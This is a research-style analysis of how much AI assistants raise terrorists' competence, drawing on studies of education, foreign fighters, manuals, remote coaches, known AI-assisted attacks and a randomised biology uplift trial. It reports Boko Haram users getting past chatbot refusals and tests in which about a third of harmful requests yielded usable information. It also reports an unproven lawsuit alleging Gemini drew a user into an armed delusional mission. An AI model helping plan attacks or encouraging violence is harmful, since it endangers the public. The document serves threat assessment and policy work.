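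In a ruling on a plot against synagogues in the Bronx, quoted in Norris's *Estimating the prevalence of entrapment in post-9/11 terrorism cases*, Judge Colleen McMahon said that James Cromitie was "incapable of committing an act of terrorism on his own" and that real terrorists would not have bothered with someone so inept. BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* reported that Norris and a colleague found informants or undercover agents in 317 of 580 terrorism prosecutions since September 2001, and signs of entrapment in most of the 317. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) proposed that an entrapment defence should depend on how likely the defendant was to offend without the government's prompting. A forecaster needs the same estimate to judge what a sting suspect would have done alone.

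Excluding the 24 plots that the authorities helped along and the three that never became plots leaves 23 cases. In four of these (17 per cent) the attacker hurt someone. The police stopped another 16 before the plotters' skill was fully tested, and the people who described those plotters already knew the plots had failed, which may have made the plans look sillier than they did at the time. Mueller and Stewart's evidence shows that many known plotters were inept, but not what share of serious plotters are.

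Attackers who are inept in one respect can still kill. Kenney told an interviewer for the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn* that the Madrid and London bombers made basic mistakes and showed "sheer sloppiness", yet both groups killed dozens of people. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was a central plotter of the 11 September attacks, the deadliest terrorist attack in history, but Mueller and Stewart note that nearly all of the many other schemes he claimed a part in failed or never came close to happening. A forecast of deaths therefore depends much more on the few plotters who are good enough at one deadly thing than on the average plotter.

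Mueller and Stewart conceded in 2012 that at least a few of the plotters, if left alone, could eventually have done serious but small-scale damage. In April 2013 two brothers set off bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds. Mueller and Stewart wrote a week later that the brothers seemed no more competent than most of their predecessors, except that they could make a working bomb. They had no money, no reliable transport and no escape plan.

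## Earlier kinds of help: education, training, manuals and remote coaches

Cases such as the Boston bombing cannot show how much of the attackers' ability came from the help they had. Attackers had schooling, training camps, manuals and online coaches long before they had AI assistants, so researchers can get closer by comparing many attackers who had one of these kinds of help with many who did not. The help was not given out at random, so the attackers who received it also differed from the others in age, commitment, connections and how closely the police watched them.

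### Education

*Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) examines whether older and better-educated attackers do better. It covers 148 Palestinian suicide bombers who set out between September 2000 and August 2005, using Israeli Security Agency reports that list each bomber's age, education, target and casualties. The bombers' average age was 21, and 18 per cent had gone beyond secondary school.

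Benmelech and Berrebi classed 42 of the 148 bombers (28 per cent) as "caught", a label that covers devices that did not work, arrests, panic and second thoughts. Judging from their percentages, this group included 3 of the 27 better-educated bombers (11 per cent) and 39 of the other 121 (32 per cent). In their regressions, some of which allowed for the bomber's organisation and the kind of target, education lowered the chance of being caught by 15 to 16 percentage points, and each extra year of age lowered it by 4 or 5. The samples are small, and 3 out of 27 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 4 to 28 per cent.

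The link between education and deaths is harder to interpret, because the organisations assigned bombers to targets. They tended to send older bombers to larger cities and better-educated ones to civilian targets. Attacks in larger cities killed 6.2 people on average, against 1.4 elsewhere, so some of the apparent effect of a bomber's ability is due to the target. Benmelech and Berrebi tried to separate the two, using the 106 bombers who were not caught. In larger cities, better-educated bombers killed 5.9 more people each than the others. In smaller places they did worse. Neither age nor education had a significant effect on the number of injuries.

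Only 24 of those 106 bombers had higher education, and they included three of the five deadliest bombers who acted alone, so a few attacks could account for much of the 5.9. The organisations may also have given their best planning and equipment to the attacks they cared about most, which would make the bombers they chose for those attacks look more capable. Timing could be another confounder, because the bombers' average age and the average death toll both varied from year to year. Deaths per attack fell from 5.6 in 2003 to 1.2 in 2005, but the controls that Benmelech and Berrebi list do not include the year.

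Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about technical help. The bombers' organisations could supply the weapon and the plan, and the bombers' own part depended on composure and judgement. A university course does not teach these for such a purpose, so education is probably a proxy for maturity and general ability, which an AI assistant cannot easily give to someone who lacks them.

The study also corrects an earlier estimate by Berrebi that 55 per cent of Palestinian suicide bombers had some higher education. In the study's own sample, the share is 18 per cent. Benmelech and Berrebi attribute the difference partly to the earlier data, which left out bombers who failed or killed nobody else, and partly to the different years covered. Removing the caught bombers from the newer sample raises the share only to 23 per cent, so leaving out failures of that kind explains only a small part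 of the difference.

### Training and fighting abroad

Time in a camp or a war zone should be closer to what an attacker needs. The terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer compared jihadist plots in the West from 1990 to 2010 and found that those involving a veteran of a foreign conflict went ahead more often and killed more often. Leduc (2016), in *Are returning foreign fighters dangerous?*, extended the data to mid-2015, and the first of these advantages disappeared:

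| Period | With a veteran, went ahead | Without a veteran, went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2010 | 14 of 49 (29%) | 10 of 57 (18%) |
| 2011 to mid-2015 | 4 of 27 (15%) | 14 of 42 (33%) |
| Whole period | 18 of 76 (24%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |

The middle row is the bottom row minus the top row, so it is reliable only if Leduc coded the older plots the same way Hegghammer did. Both gaps could be due to chance. If veterans made no difference, a gap as large as the one before 2011 would still arise nearly one time in five, and a gap as large as the later one about one time in ten.

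If the reversal is real, changes in policing and tactics may explain it. Police had good reason to watch people returning from Syria, and more attackers were choosing simple methods that need no training. Nesser's European figures fit this explanation, since foreign fighters took part in a larger share of foiled plots than of attacks.

Leduc concluded that veterans do not make plots more likely to go ahead, but the sample of 175 plots is too small to rule out a substantial effect. The true difference could be as much as 13 percentage points in either direction, and a gain of that size would be large compared with a base of 24 per cent.

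Leduc also tested whether veterans made attacks more harmful, counting deaths and injuries together. With every plot included, a cell made up entirely of veterans caused about 115 more casualties than a cell of the same size with none. Leduc then removed the three attacks that each caused more than a thousand casualties: the World Trade Center bombing of 1993, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Madrid bombings of 2004. Without them, the all-veteran cell caused about three fewer casualties, a difference that was not statistically significant.

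Leaving out the three attacks, like leaving out Breivik, is reasonable when describing a typical plot but not when estimating expected harm. If they are kept, the estimate relies on three events in which the attackers had much more than training, including, at least for 11 September, an organisation's money, planning and reserves of people.

More recent attacks give some support for a link with severity. *Fear Thy Neighbor*, a report from George Washington University's Program on Extremism, counted 395 deaths in 51 jihadist attacks in Europe and North America. According to GW Today, the university's news service, only 18 per cent of the attackers were known to have fought abroad, but they tended to take part in the deadliest attacks. The Paris attacks of November 2015 caused about a third of the deaths, so this pattern also depends on very few events.

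People who fight abroad and then attack at home are unusual in ways besides their combat experience. Hegghammer estimated that at most one in nine Western foreign fighters returned to take part in a plot, and those who did were presumably among the most committed. Groups picked some of them for the task and gave them accomplices. Most recruits also learned only basic soldiering, which is different from training for an attack in a city. Leduc therefore recommends studying formal training separately, and cites Marc Sageman's finding that training abroad doubled a network's probability of success. That finding is hard to check because Sageman's database is unpublished.

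Training camps offer supervised practice, which an AI assistant does not. If that practice raised completion rates too little to show up in 175 plots, advice alone might raise them even less. But travelling to a camp also draws attention, and the added risk of arrest may have cancelled out a real gain in skill. An assistant might provide a smaller gain without the travel.

### Manuals

Two English-language magazines, *Inspire* from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and *Rumiyah* from Islamic State, mixed propaganda with instructions for attacks. If the instructions worked as intended, the tactics they recommended should have become more common soon after publication. A comparison with 166 Islamist-inspired plots and attacks by homegrown extremists in 14 Western democracies found that some of these tactics appeared after the magazines described them, but often only after a considerable time. This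 suggests that readers were not acting on each issue as it came out.

Attacks in which someone drives a vehicle into a crowd are the clearest case of how little a match in tactics reveals about competence. *Exploring the role of instructional material in AQAP's Inspire and ISIS' Rumiyah* discusses two such attacks in 2017, in London and Stockholm, and notes that both magazines had covered the attackers' methods. Most adults can drive, so a magazine that recommends a vehicle attack supplies an idea and some encouragement, but hardly any skill. The only technical element in the two attacks was a bomb in the Stockholm truck, which did not explode.

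A tactic that appears years after an article may also owe more to news coverage of other attacks than to the article. The magazines could also have had an effect without changing tactics, by drawing in people who then used their own methods. The comparison is therefore better evidence against a rapid, direct effect of instructions than against any effect. *Exploring the role of instructional material* argues that instructions have little value unless readers are first persuaded to attack. On that view, the propaganda affects the attempt rate, and the instructions affect the success rate, if anything. The two effects are hard to separate because readers received both together.

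Attackers who want to build a weapon should gain the most from written instructions. A study led by Paul Gill found that convicted British terrorists who planned to use homemade bombs were 3.34 times as likely as the others to have learned online. An American study of Islamic State supporters, described below, found no such difference, but 84 per cent of its subjects had used the internet to learn or plan, which left few non-users to compare.

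### Remote coaches

From about 2014, members of Islamic State, many of them in Syria, coached sympathisers in other countries through social media and private messages. Unlike a manual, they could answer questions and reassure people who were nervous. By March 2017, there was evidence of contact with such a coach in 14 American cases, involving 19 people in the United States. At least eight of these cases were plots for attacks in the United States, out of 38 such plots inspired by Islamic State over three years (21 per cent). Some of the other cases involved help with travelling to join the group.

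Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017), in *ISIL's Virtual Planners*, call remote coaching a "critical terrorist innovation" that made bungling amateurs more dangerous. They argue that a coach can provide what a physical cell used to, including help choosing the target, timing and method, and can answer doubts as they arise through constant contact. Remote coaching also takes few resources. Indian officials believed that one coach was in touch with more than 800 people, and a coach abroad does not have to risk arrest by meeting recruits.

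Their best example of adaptation is a French plot in September 2016. When one woman no longer wanted to carry out the attack that her coach, Rachid Kassim, had planned for her, he quickly put her in touch with other women who were preparing an attack in Paris. The combined plot was still a competence failure, because the car bomb near Notre-Dame did not go off, and the police arrested the women.

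Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman concede that recruits often lack the skill to carry out a coach's instructions and that electronic contact raises the risk of detection. Sceptics consider these two weaknesses decisive. They argue that coaches cannot judge or control people they have never met, and that those who respond are often naive, indiscreet or troubled.

The American cases support the sceptics. In one of the eight domestic cases, a man mainly put would-be travellers in touch with the group. The other seven were attack plots, in which the only people killed were some of the plotters. In five of the seven, the recruit was also in contact with an FBI informant or undercover agent, and in one of these the coach himself had introduced them. One recruit had spent most of the previous ten years in prison, was mentally ill and had no money, so FBI informants paid for the equipment he wanted.

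Only one of the seven became a planned attack on a public event, the shooting at a cartoon exhibition in Garland, Texas, in May 2015. One of the two gunmen exchanged 109 messages with someone overseas that day. A police officer stopped the gunmen within seconds, and despite the encouragement and each other's company, they wounded only a security guard, in the ankle.

Here too, early arrests make it hard to tell how competent the recruits were, so not all seven should count as competence failures. Some of the recruits wanted to use a gun or a knife, and might have killed people if the coach had been their only adviser.

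Coaches had more success in Europe, though how much more depends on which attacks count. Online instruction played some part in 19 of 38 plots linked to Islamic State between 2014 and November 2016. The clearest deadly case is the murder of an elderly priest in northern France by two teenagers. Police suspected that a coach had influenced a man who killed two people at a police officer's home near Paris. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman also count the Berlin lorry attack of December 2016, which killed 12. The attacker had been in contact with Islamic State members, but there is no public evidence that they planned the attack with him. He also had jihadist contacts in Germany.

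Three attacks accounted for the great majority of deaths from terrorism in Europe in those years. Islamic State had trained the attackers in two of them and sent them to Europe. In the third, in Nice, no contact with a handler has come to light. Attackers trained in person thus killed far more people than those advised remotely. Islamic State presumably put its most capable people into the cells it sent, so the gap overstates the value of in-person training.

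Failures elsewhere suggest that remote coaches struggled to help with practical work. Coaches worked with a small group in India for 17 months, but its members could not use what they were sent and told the police everything after their arrest. In Australia in 2017, a handler supplied components and instructions for an attack on an airliner, but the plotters called it off at the airport. Police believed that security screening would have found the device.

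Coaches may have had more effect on whether people attacked than on how well. At least two of the American recruits had wanted to join Islamic State abroad until a coach turned them towards an attack at home. Such persuasion raises the attempt rate in the expected-harm formula, and it depends on a coach who wants an attack to happen.

### Using the internet at all

Whittaker's *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* tested whether online activity of any kind makes terrorists more successful. The study covers 231 people who acted for Islamic State in or from the United States from 2012 onwards, 92 per cent of whom had used the internet to contact like-minded people or to learn about and plan their activity.

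Online activity was associated with failure. People who learned or planned online had 0.19 times the odds of success of those who did not, and people who took part in online networks had 0.35 times the odds. Since 39 per cent of the whole group succeeded, the first ratio implies success rates of about 33 per cent for those who learned or planned online and 72 per cent for everyone else. The odds of arrest were 3.3 times as high for people who learned or planned online and 2.4 times as high for those in online networks. Many had drawn attention to themselves by advertising their views, and investigators could later search their accounts.

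"Success" here means that an attack went ahead, a traveller reached Islamic State territory, or the plot a fundraiser supported succeeded. Only 29 per cent of the group plotted an attack, while almost half travelled or tried to, so the result reflects who reached Syria as much as who carried out an attack.

The sources could also have produced much of the gap. Whittaker's coders recorded a behaviour only if a source mentioned it, and otherwise counted it as absent. Most of the detail came from court papers, and people who reached Syria usually had no court case, so successful travellers would look less active online than they were. Whittaker acknowledges that thin coverage could skew the results, and excluded 21 people about whom almost nothing was known.

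Some lone attackers acted spontaneously, which left little time for research or detection. Lone actors' odds of success were 2.7 times those of everyone else, and they were less likely to have learned online. Online learning still predicted the outcome after Whittaker controlled for this difference. Encrypted messaging, which Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman consider essential to remote planning, had no significant link with success.

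Whittaker cites two studies with similar results. One found that American terrorists who were active on social media succeeded less often than others, and the other found that lone actors who learned or planned online were less likely to kill or injure anyone. Both studies may share the problem with sources. The safest reading is that any benefit from the internet was too small to outweigh the exposure that came with it.

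Only about 7 per cent of the group used the internet to get past an obstacle in their plan, for instance by asking someone for money. Most used it to absorb propaganda, talk to others or make ordinary arrangements such as booking flights. The 7 per cent figure matters more for AI than the headline result, because a tool that helps people who are stuck would give them something they rarely got from the internet in the 2010s.

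### How an AI assistant compares

| Help | Availability | Patience | Accuracy | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Slow and costly | Teachers respond to the student | High, but on other subjects | None that suggests a plot |
| Training camp | Few places, and a risky journey | Supervised practice | Often irrelevant to a Western city | Travel and contacts |
| Manual | Anyone who finds it | None, since the text is fixed | Varies, and the reader cannot check | Downloads and possession |
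| Remote coach | Sympathisers who find one | Constant contact, but few coaches | Limited by what the coach knows of the recruit | Messages, and an open search for a coach |
| AI assistant | Almost anyone, at any hour | Unlimited follow-up questions | Broad knowledge with some confident errors | Conversations that the provider may keep |

An assistant is as easy to reach as a manual and responds to the user as a coach does, a combination no earlier kind of help offered. Being able to keep asking questions matters most to someone working alone, who has nobody else to ask. An assistant also has wider knowledge than the coaches had, but it shares their main limitation, because it learns about the user's situation only from what the user tells or shows it. A person who cannot say what has gone wrong will get poor advice, and one who lacks practical skill may not recognise a wrong answer. Both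 problems reflect Kenney's distinction between written and practical knowledge.

AI assistants differ from remote coaches mainly in purpose. A coach looked for people willing to kill, pressed them to act and promised them recognition. Companies train their assistants to refuse to help with attacks, so a would-be attacker has to get around those refusals. If the refusals hold, an assistant should lead to fewer attempts than a coach would, though it could still embolden people held back only by doubts about their own ability.

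A provider can notice a worrying conversation with an assistant and report it, and investigators may be able to obtain it later, as they did with the accounts in Whittaker's cases. However, many of the coached plotters came to the FBI's attention because they looked for company in public, and an assistant gives a person less reason to do that. Whether assistants expose plotters as often as the internet did therefore depends partly on how closely providers watch for misuse. The few attackers known to have used AI are the first evidence on that point.

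## Attackers known to have used AI

Until 2025, very few attackers were publicly known to have used AI, and the best known was Jaswant Singh Chail. He told a chatbot "girlfriend" about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, then entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. Police arrested him there, and a court later sentenced him to nine years. The chatbot encouraged him, but he needed no technical help. In July 2025, the journalist Joshua Nair reported that Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of the UK's terrorism laws, had said the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". Hall's annual report covered 2023, and several attackers in the United States and Finland had used AI tools by the time it appeared.

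### Counting the cases

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) was the first survey to focus on attack planning. Broekaert and Webber built a database of plots and attacks whose preparation involved AI, and found a notable rise during the year. Attackers used AI tools to learn about unfamiliar subjects, visualize their intended attacks, and refine their plans through conversation.

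Later counts are higher but still small. *Terrorist use of conversational AI*, by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research centre in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and October 2026. Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, has a broader tracker that includes mass violence without a political motive. By July 2026 the tracker held more than 30 public cases linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime prevention body.

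If attacks and plots occurred at the pace Europol and ISD recorded for 2025, the EU and the United States together had about 220 in the period ICCT covered. The eleven plots would be 5 per cent of that total, and a smaller share if it included Britain and Canada. Far more than 5 per cent of adults use chatbots, so investigators and reporters have probably missed most of plotters' AI use, or never made it public.

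A rising count of attackers known to have used AI is weak evidence that AI helps them. As more people use chatbots for everyday tasks, more attackers will have used one, even if the chatbots made no difference to any attack.

### The main cases

| Case | Outcome | Relevant prior skill | Help sought from AI | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Attacker died; seven people slightly hurt | Serving special forces soldier | Information for planning and about weapons | Police thought it significant; the AI company said the information was already public |
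| New Orleans, January 2025 | 14 people killed; police shot the attacker dead | Army veteran | Smart glasses, used for reconnaissance | No sign that it supplied a missing skill |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Attacker died; four people hurt | Long interest in explosives, and an accomplice | Information about explosives | Unclear |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Three pupils stabbed | None needed | Help with preparation | Unclear |
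| Delhi, November 2025 | More than a dozen people killed | Several suspects were doctors | Information about making a weapon | Prosecutors cite it, along with online video |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Arrest before any attack | Not known | Planning, according to police | Too early to tell |

In Las Vegas, Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a vehicle that exploded outside a hotel. The local sheriff said it was the first U.S. case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already available online and had warned against harmful acts. Livelsberger had far more relevant training than almost any lone attacker, so the chatbot may have saved him time without giving him an ability he lacked. The low number of casualties doesn't show incompetence, because he left notes describing the explosion as a wake-up call and the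 FBI treated the case as a suicide.

The attack in New Orleans killed the most people of any Western case in the table, but AI probably contributed the least to it. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI) treats it as one of three high-profile AI cases from early 2025. Broekaert and Clarke, who study how terrorists adopt technology, describe the technology as smart glasses that the attacker used for reconnaissance. He then drove a truck into a crowd, which caused all the deaths. The technically demanding part of the attack was a competence failure, because the explosive devices he had left nearby did not go off. If Tech Against Terrorism's tracker includes New Orleans, the attack accounts for up to a fifth of the deaths the tracker links to AI.

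The Palm Springs bombing is a better candidate for a case in which AI mattered. Guy Bartkus, who had no known professional training, built a working bomb and set it off outside a fertility clinic. According to court papers, he used an AI chat program to research explosives, an accomplice supplied materials, and the two men had experimented together earlier in the year. Bartkus therefore had practice and materials as well as written advice, and the court papers cannot establish how well he would have done without the AI program.

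The Delhi case is the deadliest in which a chatbot is said to have given technical information. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism linked the attack to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell that used ChatGPT for research. India's National Investigation Agency filed charges in May 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 CSIS brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, cites reports that the main accused learned from YouTube as well as ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been essential.

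The Delhi blast is hard to compare with the 2007 attacks in London and Glasgow, where doctors without AI tried to set off car bombs and killed no one outside their group. Indian police had seized a large stock of explosives from the Delhi network shortly before the blast, which suggests that the network was much better supplied than the 2007 group. Some officials also suspected that the car in Delhi exploded before the driver meant it to. If they were right, the deaths don't show that the attackers were competent.

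In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) examined the Las Vegas and Pirkkala attacks and the case of a man accused of making explosive devices and throwing one onto subway tracks in New York. Nobody was hurt in the New York incident. Wells concluded that the specific effect of AI was hard to determine, and that no publicly known case up to September 2025 appeared to involve a capability the attacker could not easily have obtained elsewhere.

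Known cases so far offer little evidence that using an AI assistant exposes plotters before they attack. In Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Delhi, investigators described the AI use only after the explosion. Early arrests prompted by a provider's report may be harder to identify, because police do not always disclose what first alerted them.

### Encouragement without skill

Some cases have more to do with the attempt rate than with competence. According to Cook (2026), *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, the 16-year-old in Pirkkala wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". He allegedly shared a manifesto in chat groups and recorded the attack. Since he used a knife, any effect of the chatbot would have been on whether he went through with the attack or how well he prepared.

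A lawsuit in Florida makes a much stronger claim. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew his son into a delusion and sent him on a mission to intercept a vehicle that did not exist. According to Dexter Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, Gavalas went armed to a site near Miami airport in September 2025. No attack took place, and he killed himself days later. Google responds that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The claims remain unproven.

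If the allegation is true, the chatbot prompted an attempt by someone who would otherwise not have made one, without making him any more capable. A forecast that considers only whether AI corrects attackers' mistakes would leave out such attempts. Remote coaches may also have prompted people to attempt attacks they would not otherwise have attempted, but they did so intentionally.

### An armed group that adopted AI

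The strongest evidence of practical gains from AI comes not from lone attackers but from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria that has killed thousands. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published a study of the group based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of its two rival factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions had set up units that put commanders' questions to several commercial chatbots and passed back advice. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. It also reports that jihadists from abroad, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and that 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one of the sessions. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*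 reports that each unit had five to 20 people.

The factions sought help with weapons, tactics, logistics, their own security and reviewing operations that had gone badly. Former members said that the chatbots sometimes refused, but that trained users could deal with the refusals. They also described gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich told AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought" (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*).

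In one episode, a commander wanted to copy a film stunt to get past the defences around military bases, and the group asked a chatbot how to do it. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died practising and eight succeeded. Ingram writes that they then took the base. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." In this case, however, the group still went through a great deal of fatal trial and error after getting the advice. An insurgent army could absorb those losses, but one such mistake would end a lone attacker's plot.

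The study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Ingram points out that the evidence is testimony, with no computer records or proof that the fighters became more lethal. Former members may also credit AI with improvements that came from experience or from the foreign trainers who introduced it. The conflict had already killed about 43,000 people, so the fighters were experienced before they had chatbots.

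ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, describes the study's interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. These are the people most likely to have used AI or seen its results, so they are good witnesses to how the units worked, but not to how much difference the AI's advice made across the whole organisation.

Accounts of the study also disagree about dates. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner, which interviewed Juelich, gives 2025 and 2026. ASIS International reports that most of the AI use took place in 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then, but the models have also become far more capable, so the study may understate what a similar group could get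 from an AI system now if the safeguards failed.

The gains might not carry over to a lone attacker. Boko Haram already had weapons, money, a place to practise and people willing to die in training, so good advice may have been one of the few things it lacked. Most lone attackers lack several of these too, and have no trainers to show them how to use the tools, although people have become more familiar with chatbots since 2024.

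### Three readings of the evidence

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this record. In the spring of 2026, before Juelich's study appeared, sceptics accepted that chatbots speed up propaganda, translation and research on targets, but saw little evidence that AI had made terrorists much better at carrying out attacks. They argued that terrorists could already study targets online, that assistants still make errors, and that attackers tend to choose weapons that are cheap, reliable and close to hand.

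The sceptics also note that after 2001 officials repeatedly warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and then of devastating cyberattacks. Researchers have not confidently attributed any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and in the meantime attackers killed people with knives and vehicles. This is a good reason to doubt purely imagined scenarios, but a weaker reason to dismiss a tool that terrorists already use. Juelich found operational use that researchers had largely missed because they studied what groups post online.

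Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to reinforce existing trends, including the shift towards decentralised groups and lone actors, rather than create new forms of terrorism. Untrained people often fail through stress, inexperience or poor organisation, which better information does not fix, so Byman and Subrahmanian predict "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". They add that small gains still matter where lone actors are already a serious threat or where a capable group, such as Boko Haram, mounts many attacks. Governments will also use AI, which could raise the chance of detection, though with some loss of privacy.

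Kempkey and colleagues rate increases in the attempt rate and the success rate of attacks planned with AI help as a "realistic possibility" in the near term. On the British intelligence scale they use, that phrase means a probability of roughly 40 to 50 per cent. They rate both increases as "likely or probable", or 55 to 75 per cent, once AI systems can carry out tasks themselves. They acknowledge limited evidence that AI substantially improved outcomes in the 2025 cases.

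Proponents of all three positions accept that AI saves attackers time, and none claim that the cases so far prove a large gain in skill. The middle position, that AI modestly raises the competence of weak attackers, would be hard to confirm from a few dozen cases, so the lack of evidence sceptics point to does not rule it out.

The sceptics and Kempkey and colleagues differ mainly over how much to infer about systems that attackers have not yet used. The sceptics give most weight to demonstrated use and worry that speculation will divert money and attention from more ordinary threats. Kempkey and colleagues base their argument on the barriers that attackers still face. They argue that an AI assistant can already answer questions without involving another person, and that if it could also do some of the work, it would be easier to turn a plan into an attack. Their argument depends on attackers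 gaining access to such systems, and they do not forecast when that will happen.

Repeated cases of untrained people succeeding at difficult methods, with records showing that an AI assistant solved problems that had stopped them, would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view. If chatbot use became common among plotters but complex attacks stayed as rare and unsuccessful as before, that would be evidence against Kempkey and colleagues' view.

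### What case reports cannot show

The known cases are a biased sample. Reporters write about attacks that hurt people, and investigators look hardest at the devices of people who have attacked. People who gave up after a chatbot refused to help, gave a useless answer or talked them out of it will rarely appear in any record. No one has counted the AI-assisted plots that failed or were abandoned, so no one can calculate a success rate.

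Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 people plot attacks and 100 of them use an AI assistant. If 10 per cent of plots succeed with or without the assistant, the public will learn of 10 AI-assisted attacks. If the assistant's errors cut the success rate of assisted plots to 8 per cent, the public will learn of 8, and news coverage will look much the same. The number of AI-assisted attacks therefore cannot show whether the assistant helped the attackers, hindered them or made no difference.

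Even if researchers knew how many AI-assisted plots failed, they would still need to know what each attacker would have done without the assistant. Some would have searched the web or watched videos, as the Delhi suspect reportedly did. Some would have chosen an easier weapon, which might have killed more people. Others might have dropped the idea. Prosecutors have little reason to find out, because a chatbot conversation helps them prove intent whether or not the answers were any good.

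Comparing many plots with and without AI use would help, provided that researchers recorded AI use as carefully for foiled and failed plots as for completed attacks. They would need about 200 plots in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate, from 10 to 20 per cent. The largest public count has just over 30 cases. The groups would also differ in age, motive and choice of weapon, as they did in the studies of education and foreign fighting.

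Few cases are available to study, but researchers can also test AI assistants directly. Tech Against Terrorism put more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 AI models, and 32 per cent of the requests produced usable information, according to the German broadcaster DW. This shows that refusals are unreliable, but not whether a person could have used the information. Researchers can test that only by giving some people an assistant and others none.

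## Controlled trials and expert forecasts of AI assistance

A randomised controlled trial assigns a tool by chance, so the people who get it should not differ systematically from those who don't. The studies of education and foreign fighting were not randomised. Before 2025, trials of AI help with dangerous skills were small and mostly done on paper, with participants typically writing plans or looking up information. The few public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers published that July, credited only Anthropic with a trial on human participants. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with an AI model and some without.

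### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

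The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus, but used low-risk material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure, registered before the trial began, was success at all three "core" tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) and four in the AI group (5.2 per cent) achieved this.

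Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| First core task | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Follow-up | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

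None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference on the first core task came closest, and people in the AI group also completed that task about six days earlier and in fewer attempts.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help from AI. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13 per cent would take roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

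The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI help multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group reached the step. The 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

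Success was concentrated in a few people. If success on the second core task were unrelated to success on the third, about 2 per cent of the internet group and 3 per cent of the AI group would have completed both, but at least 6.6 and 5.2 per cent did, respectively. Many models of attacks multiply the average success rates for separate stages, which here would have understated how many novices completed them all. The numbers of people are tiny, but the pattern fits the idea that some novices are more able or more persistent than others.

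### What the trial leaves out

The trial measured one part of the success rate in the expected-harm formula, and left out most of what decides whether a plot becomes an attack:

- *Intent.* The researchers paid people to attend. Whether an assistant would lead more people to attempt an attack is a separate question, and no trial of willing volunteers could answer it.
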